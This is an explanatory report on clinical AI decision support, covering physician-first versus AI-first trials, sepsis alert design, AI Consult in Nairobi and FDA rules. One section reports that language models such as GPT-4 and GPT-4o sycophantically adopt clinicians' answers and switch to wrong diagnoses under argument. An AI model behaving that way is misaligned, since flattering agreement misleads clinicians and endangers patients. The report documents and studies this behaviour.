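Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's output revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. On findings where radiologists usually agree with each other, accuracy when the AI was right was 96% with the output shown at once and 94% with it shown afterwards. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 62% and 66%. Radiologists who judged first therefore seemed to be misled less by wrong advice but also helped less by correct advice, as expected if they anchored on their own answers, though these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

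Overall accuracy was 91% when radiologists saw the AI's output at once and 90% when they judged first, while the AI alone scored 94%. These figures overstate performance because only 7% of the findings were present, so reporting nothing would have scored 93%. The share of present findings that radiologists missed is more informative, and it hardly differed between the two groups (16% and 17%).

Radiologists who had the AI's output from the start were also more likely to say they would ask a colleague when they saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged (22% of cases, compared with 9% in the clinician-first group). The accuracy results don't reflect this, and in practice a colleague might catch some of the errors. But the radiologists were reading single images of dogs without the clinical history, and they knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

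### Physicians with a customised GPT-4

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if the physician or a language model judges first. They recruited 70 US physicians between December 2024 and January 2025, almost all in internal medicine, and used the same written cases and scoring as the earlier GPT-4 trial on diagnosis. They customised GPT-4 with detailed instructions, without further training.

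The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted each case into the system and saw its list of five possible diagnoses and seven next steps before giving their own answers. The 43 in the clinician-first group answered using their usual reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. They could revise their answers after seeing the AI's analysis.

The system could also combine the two analyses into a list of possible diagnoses, showing whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed each one and the evidence for and against it. Physicians could then discuss the case with the system before submitting a final answer.

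The AI-first group scored 85% and the clinician-first group 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources. After adjustment, the AI-first and clinician-first groups differed by 3.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

The abstract gives the AI's score when working alone as 90%, but the results section gives 87%. The discussion mentions a median of 89.5%, so the higher figure is probably the median and the lower one the mean. Neither group of physicians outscored the AI by either figure, though the comparison was imprecise because it used only 30 of the AI's answers.

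The order seemed to matter more for the final diagnosis and next steps, where the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). The groups did not clearly differ in how well they listed evidence for and against each diagnosis. The 8.9-point difference was one of several secondary comparisons, and Everett and colleagues describe the whole trial as exploratory.

In the clinician-first group, the score for actionable decisions rose in 36% of cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8%. Most of the drops were one point out of four, so they may include small losses as well as switches from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. Losses in the AI-first group can't be counted because its physicians recorded no answers before seeing the AI's analysis.

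The two groups differed in more than the order. The synthesis appeared automatically in the clinician-first group but was optional in the AI-first group. The system failed to display it in 10% of clinician-first cases. Six physicians, all in the clinician-first group, didn't always follow the instructions, and some of them pasted in the case without their own answers.

The 75% for conventional resources is the clinician-first group's score before it saw the AI, so some of that group's improvement could have come from reviewing the case a second time. A second review can't explain the AI-first group's advantage over conventional resources, because the two scores come from different physicians.

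Everett and colleagues attribute the gains to their customised system, because plain GPT-4 had added only about two points in the earlier trial. Physicians may instead have done better simply because they reliably saw a complete answer from the model. A facilitator showed all of them how to paste in the whole case, and only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

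### When the AI sees the clinician's answer

Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. To check whether it did, they compared 29 of its analyses from each group with physicians' initial answers to the same cases. GPT-4's analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not received the physician's answers, and in 48% when it had. Complete overlap on next steps rose from 24% to 52%.

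The sample covered only two of the six cases, but the increase is large. The instruction evidently didn't keep GPT-4's analysis independent. Language models often agree with their users too readily. This tendency, called sycophancy, may come from training that rewards answers people like.

This makes the second opinion less useful in two ways. Suppose a clinician who is right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time answer a yes-or-no question independently. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If the AI simply repeats the clinician's answer in half of all cases, they are right only 83% of the time when they agree, though their agreement looks just as reassuring. The AI also offers half as many useful corrections, because it can't correct an answer it repeats.

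Newer models have the same weakness to different degrees. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. They gave each model the case alone, then with a clinician's reasoning. When that reasoning included the correct diagnosis, the models were 20.4 percentage points more likely to list it, although some of this gain came from repeating the clinician's diagnosis. When the reasoning left it out, they were 5.4 points less likely to list it. This loss was 29.8 points for GPT-4o but close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

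The researchers also had a simulated clinician argue with the models, in effect measuring the models' own helpful and harmful switching rates. GPT-4o switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one every time, but it also switched from a right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. With its reasoning setting on, GPT-5 made the helpful switch in about 27% of cases and the harmful one in about 6%, so a model that resists bad arguments may also resist good ones.

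For models that agree too readily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's answer before entering the clinician's. The clinician can still judge the case without seeing the AI's answer. The software could send the case to the model in a fresh conversation, save the answer and hide it until the clinician has recorded a judgement, so that neither initial answer could influence the other. The two could then be compared in a separate step, with the AI's original answer kept on screen in case the model changed its position during the discussion.

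This design would be limited when the AI relies on case notes the clinician wrote. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may record the cough in detail and forget to ask about leg swelling, so the AI would be working from notes skewed toward pneumonia. The problem is smaller for an AI that reads only the image, because it never receives the radiologist's opinion.

If a clinician has already shared an opinion with the AI, expressing doubt about that opinion can make the AI's answers more accurate when the opinion is wrong. When Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning, three newer models recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of good input. The statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the clinician's most dangerous suggestions.

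### Why the best order varies

Two further experiments on diagnosis had conflicting results. In the first, *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025), physicians thought aloud while diagnosing cases. They did best when the AI's advice came after their own initial diagnosis, less well when it came with the clinical information, and worst with no AI advice. Those who diagnosed first had studied the case more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They were also better at telling right advice from wrong, so recording a judgement first did not simply make them resist the AI's advice.

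*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* found little difference in accuracy between the two orders on 82 difficult hormone-related cases. Five junior specialists who made their own diagnosis first scored between 47.6% and 56.1% with the AI's help. Three others who had its output from the start scored between 45.1% and 59.8%. Unlike Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists, the specialists who diagnosed first gave final diagnoses closer to the AI's than those who saw its output from the start. The groups were tiny and contained different people, so individual habits could explain this.

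The kind of revision required may explain part of the disagreement between studies. The veterinary radiologists had to reopen a finished image and reverse a yes-or-no answer, and the AI gave no reasons. A physician can often improve a finished treatment plan by adding a forgotten test, without having to admit that the rest was wrong. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians planned treatment before seeing the AI's recommendations. Their original plans fell short mainly because they left things out. After the physicians saw the recommendations, their agreement with guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, with very few harmful edits.

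People may also give up an answer more readily when they know it is weak. The same physicians left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of familiar clinic cases but only 7.5% of cases from specialist care, where their agreement with guidelines doubled.

But clinicians don't always stick to a yes-or-no decision about an image. PRAIM's radiologists changed their reading after 48% of alerts, while the veterinary radiologists changed theirs in about 5% of disagreements with the AI. PRAIM's alerts were rare and concerned possible cancer, whereas the veterinary radiologists had 33 results to review for every image, many of them about minor findings.

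Which order works better also depends on how accurate the AI is, as does the effect of firm wording. The AI in Everett and colleagues' study scored higher than the unaided physicians, so any order that gave it more influence had an advantage.

### Making clinicians stop and think

Asking clinicians to record their own judgement first is one way to make them reflect. Designers can also show the AI's advice only on request, or delay it to give the clinician time to think. Fogliato and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, such measures improved people's performance and reduced their reliance on AI, but slowed them down. These measures also lowered people's trust in the AI and their willingness to work with it. However, most research on people working with AI doesn't test clinicians.

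In screening, even a ten-second wait would add about a quarter to the 39 seconds that PRAIM's radiologists spent, on average, on an examination tagged "normal". Less of that time would be lost if they looked at the mammogram while they waited.

Asking clinicians for a provisional answer before showing them the AI's may add little time. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists spent an average of about 190 seconds on each image whichever came first. In the GPT-4 trial, physicians took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap widened to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. But all six came from the same group, so excluding them makes the comparison less fair.

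Clinicians' acceptance of the AI varied more than the time they took. The veterinary radiologists found the AI useful for 36% of images when they saw its output at once and 17% when they had to answer first (p = 0.11). Those who answered first also rated it lower for speed (2.5 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale), although they had taken no longer on average. By contrast, about 95% of the physicians in each group of the GPT-4 trial said they would use the system in their daily work. They had volunteered for a study of AI, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most, but the system also gave reasons for its answers and let them discuss the case.

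A system can also require radiologists to give reasons for their decisions. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking them to explain why they disagree with a high-confidence AI prediction about a critical finding, or requiring a second radiologist's opinion. This would make disagreeing more work than agreeing, so a tired radiologist might accept a wrong answer to avoid the extra work. Asking radiologists which finding supports their final diagnosis, whether or not it matches the AI's, would avoid that bias. It would also fit Dratsch's suggestion, in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), that users should feel accountable for their own decisions.

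## Delivering the prediction within clinical work

In the experiments on order, the researchers made sure every clinician saw the AI's output. On a ward, a patient's predicted risk of sepsis can rise while nobody has the chart open, or trigger a pop-up that a busy nurse closes unread. The prediction has to reach someone who can act on it in time, without taking too much attention from other patients.

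### From a score to the patient

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff in two San Diego emergency departments receive predictions from COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis. Once an hour, the software takes each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and other conditions from the record and estimates the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. If a patient is too unlike those in its training data, it labels the case "indeterminate" to avoid a false alarm. The hospital set the threshold to flag 80% of patients with sepsis. In earlier tests at that threshold, about one alert in five was correct.

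The alerts go to nurses, because an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and may not open the right chart in time. An alert appears only when a nurse opens the patient's chart. It lists the main factors behind the score and offers three responses: no infection suspected, treatment or tests already in progress, or "will notify MD immediately". A nurse who chooses the last can message the doctor from the same window. Any response silences the alert for 8 or 12 hours. The alert never appears for patients whose sepsis treatment has begun.

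A correct prediction can fail at any of these steps. The nurse may be with another patient and not open the chart for an hour, or may message a doctor who is in the middle of a resuscitation. If the nurse answers "no infection suspected" at noon, the system won't prompt again until 8 pm, even if the patient gets worse.

The hospital spent about six months preparing. It surveyed nurses, revised the alert with them, and ran the model silently while physicians checked its output. After the launch in December 2022, each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month and left only about 6% of them unanswered.

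### The arithmetic of false alarms

The sepsis model in an earlier example had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 5% of the 1,000 ward patients developed sepsis. Suppose only 2% do. The model then flags 16 of the 20 patients who will develop sepsis and 98 of the 980 who won't. Of the 114 alerts, 14% are true, or about one in seven. In general, if p is the share of patients who develop the condition,

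share of alerts that are true = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The same model produces very different results depending on how common sepsis is:

| Patients who develop sepsis | True alerts per 1,000 patients | False alerts per 1,000 patients | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
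| 0.5% | 4 | about 100 | 4% |

A hospital that extends an alert from intensive care to every ward moves down this table. At a prevalence of 2%, specificity would have to be about 98.4% for half the alerts to be true.

These figures count each patient once, but many systems recalculate the score every few minutes. A nurse looking at an alert wants to know how likely this patient is to develop sepsis soon, and that probability is usually lower than the per-patient figure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that 14.5% of alerts from one widely used model were true when each hospital stay counted once, but only about 4% were true when each prediction counted separately, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one.

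Whether one correct alert in seven is acceptable depends on what staff do in response. If a nurse spends two minutes with the patient after each alert, the 114 alerts take 3.8 hours, or about 14 minutes for each septic patient found, which is a good use of time. If staff give antibiotics after every alert, 98 patients receive them needlessly.

Too many false or unimportant alerts lead to alert fatigue, in which clinicians dismiss alerts without considering them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of their sepsis alerts in 2023.

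Alert fatigue can make a less sensitive threshold safer, and a hospital that chooses its threshold from the model's accuracy alone will miss this. If staff respond to only half of the 114 alerts, they find 8 of the 20 septic patients. Raising the threshold might lower sensitivity to 60% and raise specificity to 97%, which would produce about 41 alerts, 12 of them true. If staff respond to 90% of these, they find about 11 septic patients, even though the model flags fewer of them.

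### The same warning as a pop-up or an icon

The clearest test of how delivery affects clinicians is a randomised trial reported in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025). Both groups had the same model, threshold and available actions, and differed only in how the warning reached the clinician.

The trial ran for six months in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, raise the risk of suicide, but not all of these clinics asked every patient about it. When a patient checked in, a model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the estimate was at least 2%, the record system randomly showed either a pop-up window and an icon in the patient's summary panel, or only the icon. The icon was labelled "elevated suicide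 risk score", and clinicians who saw only the icon could open the same window by hovering over it.

| | Pop-up and icon | Icon only |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The odds of deciding to assess the patient were 17.7 times as high with the pop-up (95% interval 6.4 to 48.8). The difference in documented assessments was smaller but still large. Only about half of the clinicians who chose to assess a patient after a pop-up recorded an assessment. Some may have asked the questions without writing anything down, and others may have clicked the button just to close the pop-up.

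In the same season a year earlier, when there was no alert, clinicians in these clinics documented an assessment for 8% of patients with similar predicted risk. The pop-up clearly raised that rate, but the icon may have had no effect. The icon's rate was only 4%, but it probably did not reduce assessments, because the 4% seems to count only those that followed a decision recorded through the alert. It could leave out clinicians who asked about suicide without using the icon.

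The trial can't show whether the pop-up prevents suicide. Walsh and colleagues designed it to measure screening, and the records showed no suicide attempts in either group within 30 days. That is surprising, because the model's average estimates of 3.3% to 3.4% imply about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. The records may have missed attempts that other hospitals treated, but the model probably also overestimated the risk in these clinics. The alerts are unlikely to have prevented 19 attempts, since most patients had no documented assessment.

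The trial also didn't measure alert fatigue. Its 71 clinicians each saw about four pop-ups on average in six months, because the model flagged only 8% of visits. Clinicians who see four pop-ups an hour may well ignore most of them.

### Two versions of Epic's sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals have used a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model's first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study's measure of how well the model ranked patients was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

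Wong and colleagues found that Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

Most of those correct alerts would not have changed treatment. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time, so the model flagged about 38 stays for each patient whom an alert might have helped. The researchers and Epic disagreed partly because they defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes, which he considered an imprecise way to identify sepsis and its onset.

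The first version also used antibiotics as a predictor, so some of its alerts may have come only after a doctor suspected an infection.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it did better than the old one at every site.

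False alarms remain a problem. At a threshold that flagged 60% of patients with sepsis, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed the condition. The model recalculates its scores every 15 minutes, and only 2% to 4% of scores above the threshold came within four hours of the start of sepsis. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but didn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

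The threshold that flagged 60% of septic patients also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

The 60% figure overstates the share of patients with sepsis that the model would flag, because it leaves out those who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, for whom the model can't give reliable predictions. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all patients with sepsis, so the model would have flagged only about 42% of the total.

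When the new model identified sepsis before clinicians showed signs of recognising it, the median lead ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. That may be enough time to help, but Wong and colleagues did not study whether patients did better.

### Prompt answers and survival

TREWS, a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins, has a better record of getting staff to respond. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, it raised 31,591 alerts during 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. In response to clinicians' feedback, the version at one hospital waited for a sign of organ damage before alerting. This should reduce false alarms, but it delays the alert for some patients with sepsis.

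In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported that patients had lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter hospital stays when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert promptly. They did not randomly assign patients to prompt or late confirmation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the alert.

To see why, suppose 1,000 patients have sepsis and the alert makes no difference to any of them. Half have obvious symptoms and an 8% risk of death, and half have confusing symptoms and a 16% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones.

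| Response | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 400 | 200 | 64 | 10.7% |
| Late or none | 100 | 300 | 56 | 14.0% |

Patients who receive a prompt response to an alert can die less often even if the alert itself has no effect. Researchers can adjust for age, blood pressure and other recorded differences, but the record may not show how unwell the patient looked or how busy the ward was. The bias can also make a useful alert look ineffective if clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients.

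COMPOSER's results on antibiotics have the same weakness. For a typical 80-year-old man, Boussina and colleagues estimated that antibiotics came 7.7 hours after arrival when the nurse chose to notify the doctor, and 14.5 hours when the nurse suspected no infection. The notification may have sped up treatment, but nurses presumably chose "no infection suspected" for patients who looked less septic, and those patients would probably have received antibiotics later anyway.

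The main study of COMPOSER avoids this problem by comparing all patients with sepsis before and after the launch, regardless of how staff responded. In-hospital mortality was 10.3% among 5,065 patients before the launch and 9.5% among 1,152 afterwards. Boussina and colleagues estimated that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER, so they credit the system with a reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5).

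More than half of that reduction therefore comes from a rise that the study's statistical model predicted but nobody observed. The prediction may be right, since the model allowed for the season and the launch was in winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. However, mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and the study followed patients for less than five months after the launch.

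Staff also completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments and tests for 53.4% of patients, compared with an expected 48.4%. This makes a real benefit more plausible, but the months of training may have contributed as well as the alerts. The study did not examine patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so it can't show how many of them received unnecessary antibiotics.

### Trials that measured what happened to patients

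Randomised trials of alerts avoid most of these problems. In all but one of the trials here, one group had the AI's alert and the other did not, so they test the model, display and response together. Walsh and colleagues' trial varied only the delivery.

The strongest result for an alert comes from a trial by Lin and colleagues (2024) of an AI that reads electrocardiograms. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that the trial included 15,965 patients under the care of 39 physicians. For patients in the AI group, the physician received the AI's report, along with a warning if the AI predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients had died in the AI group, compared with 4.3% in the control group.

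That is about one fewer death for every 140 patients. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points, so the benefit could be very small. But the reduction was mainly among patients whose electrocardiograms the AI had classified as high-risk (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.90), which makes sense because those are the patients for whom a warning should matter. Death is also much harder to misjudge than the quality of a diagnosis.

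Physicians could have patients in both groups, so they may have applied what they learned from the alerts to patients in the other group, making the benefit look smaller, as can also happen with AI Consult. But *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* notes that several of the researchers declared a financial interest in the system, which is a good reason for others to repeat the trial.

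An alert for a specific emergency can lead more directly to treatment than this warning, which didn't tell the physician what was wrong. The cardiovascular review describes another trial in Taiwan, with 43,234 patients, in which an AI detected a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. In the emergency department, the median time from arrival to opening the blocked artery was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 minutes without. Doctors have good reasons to want to open the artery sooner, but this result doesn't prove that the alerts improved survival.

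Rossetti and colleagues (2025) tested CONCERN, a score that uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping to identify hospital patients who are getting worse. A worried nurse may check a patient more often or add extra notes before the vital signs clearly change. The researchers randomly assigned whole hospital units instead of individual patients, and reported a lower risk of death where care teams had the score. Assigning whole units makes clinicians less likely to apply what they learn from the score to patients in the comparison group, but the units may differ in staffing or in how ill their patients are, so the trial needs many of them.

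There is less randomised evidence on sepsis alerts. Boussina and colleagues cite a trial of 142 patients in which a machine-learning alert reduced deaths and shortened hospital stays. They also cite a small trial of Epic's model at one hospital, where alerts went to pharmacists as well as prescribers. Patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital. A mediocre model may be useful if the alert reaches someone who can get antibiotics to the patient quickly, but the trial didn't separately test the effect of alerting pharmacists.

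*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it. Earlier antibiotics should help these patients, but these figures don't measure how much.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

AI Consult checks every decision in a clinic visit, not just the risk of one disease. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built it on GPT-4o for its clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship.

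The first version, in 2024, gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct. In January 2025, Penda replaced it with a version that runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes so far to the model. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still keep their original decision.

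*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* describes how much the details of delivery mattered. The developers first tried checking the record when the patient was about to leave for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to change it. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check of notes the clinician was still writing, which produced another red alert. Without the green tick, clinicians waited to see whether a warning was coming. The developers also had to relax the rules on medical histories because the alerts required more detail than a busy clinic could record.

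Penda tested the new version in nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. It randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult. For the others, the software ran the same checks but hid the results, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left only slightly fewer red alerts unresolved than the comparison group would have. Managers reviewed the alerts and found them generally good. They then appointed a colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how their response to red alerts compared with their peers'. They also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because a warning about a prescription is of little use after the patient has collected the drugs.

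After that, clinicians resolved many more of the red alerts, and the tool's effect on errors grew. The hidden checks help rule out a general change at the clinics, but they don't isolate the effect of coaching, because clinicians had also had a month's practice and engineers had cut the average wait for a response to under three seconds. A clinician can sometimes clear a red alert by improving the notes without changing the care, so fewer unresolved alerts don't always mean better decisions.

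Experience with AI Consult also suggests that clinicians will sometimes tolerate frequent interruptions. Its first checks produced a red alert in 45% of visits at the start of the study and 35% by the end. A clinician with the median number of visits would have had a red alert in roughly 14 visits a week, whereas each nurse using COMPOSER received fewer than two alerts a month. Yet all the clinicians with AI Consult who answered a survey said it had improved their care. Perhaps they put up with the interruptions because the alerts were usually relevant and they could act on them at once. Their managers were also tracking their responses, so they had less freedom to ignore the alerts than most hospital staff have.

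### Fewer errors, but not fewer treatment failures

To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 55% to 48%.

These are large improvements, but the physicians reviewed the notes, not the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where a clinician who asked a question but didn't record the answer looks the same as one who never asked. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the physicians.

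Patients' own reports were less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients in each group answered the call.

NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports on a later, larger test of patient outcomes, a randomised trial of AI Consult with more than 9,600 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group, a difference that was not significant. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar.

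Independent clinicians, who didn't know which group had used the AI, again rated the AI group's notes and treatment plans higher. Neither study found a clear benefit for patients.

The two results are compatible. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so most errors have no visible consequence. If, for example, one treatment error in 50 leads to treatment failure, preventing errors in 7 of every 100 visits would prevent 0.14 failures per 100 visits. The failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.9%, a change too small for a trial of this size to detect.

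The trial also cannot rule out a small harm. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the difference in treatment failure runs from about 0.4 percentage points lower with AI to 0.8 points higher. The interval would be wider if it accounted for each clinician treating many patients. A trial would need about 63,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.7%. The trial's researchers say that detecting modest effects on rarer outcomes, such as hospital admission and death, could take more than 100,000.

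## How law separates advice from autonomous action

AI Consult was an adviser because a clinical officer in Nairobi who received a red alert from it could acknowledge the alert and keep the original prescription. US law exempts some advisory software from regulation as a medical device but regulates other advisory software along with autonomous systems, so its main distinction is not between advice and autonomy. For example, a chest X-ray program is a device even if a radiologist checks every result.

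Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in non-binding guidance on clinical decision support. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, made a minor correction to one issued on 6 January, which had replaced guidance from 2022. Critics said the 2022 guidance added conditions that weren't in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued the 6 January revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of that size.

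### The four criteria

Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from a system such as electrocardiogram leads.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
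4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

The difference between medical information and a signal can be small. A single blood glucose result is information, but the FDA treats the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. A radiologist's written report is information, though the image it describes is not. Software could therefore be exempt if it suggested follow-up for a patient whose report mentions low bone density, but not if it measured the bone density from the scan.

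### Options, directives and enforcement discretion

The third criterion allows software to influence a clinician's judgement but not to replace or direct it. The FDA accepts a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a single specific output or directive. Software that ranks treatments for a patient with atrial fibrillation could be exempt, but not if it instructs the clinician to start a particular blood thinner.

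When only one treatment is clinically appropriate, this rule would encourage developers to pad the list with worse ones. The FDA avoids this through enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules in such cases if the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Such software is still legally a device, so its developer depends on the FDA's policy staying the same.

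The guidance gives examples of cases where only one option is appropriate, but no general test for recognising them. Such cases will be hard to identify for conditions like sepsis, where experts often disagree about treatment.

The experiments on wording give mixed support for offering options instead of directives. In the crisis hotline experiment, the AI's bias affected people's decisions when it gave instructions, but not when it only raised flags. In the sepsis treatment experiment, however, people still over-relied on the AI when it gave them a list of options to consider.

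### What the software has to show

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state who should use it, for which patients, and what data it needs. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, which patients' data they used, and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and flag missing or unexpected data. A bar chart of influential features is not enough on its own. These recommendations apply even if the algorithm is complex or secret, although developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

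The FDA's examples show how much information a program may need to provide to avoid being classed as a device. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. It is not a device because it provides the full study reports, summarises the strength of each, and identifies the ones that best match the patient. Another program ranks depression treatments in much the same way but neither provides the full reports nor identifies the best-matching studies, so it is a device.

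A third program uses the written findings from a mammogram to suggest follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it too remains a device because clinicians can't see which variables influenced a recommendation or whether the developers tested the program on separate data.

Software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion, because the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency cites a 2004 aerospace conference paper to support its claim that urgency increases automation bias.

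### Three products under the same rules

Suppose a program reads a patient's diagnosis of kidney failure, test results and age, and lists the treatments that clinical guidelines recommend. It uses only medical information, offers options, and leaves the clinician time to think. If the program also names the guidelines, shows how the patient matches them and reports any missing data, it is exempt.

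A heart-risk program uses a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and the result of a blood test for heart strain to predict the risk of future cardiovascular events. The FDA lists this program as an example of enforcement discretion. If the program were instead designed to predict events in the next 24 hours, it would remain under FDA oversight as a device. The guidance gives no reason beside that example, but its rule on urgent decisions provides one. Clinicians wouldn't have time to read the program's explanation, so improving it wouldn't help.

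Sepsis alerts are devices for the same reason. In this report's first example, the alert for the woman recovering from bowel surgery would be a device even if it listed every measurement behind her 30% risk.

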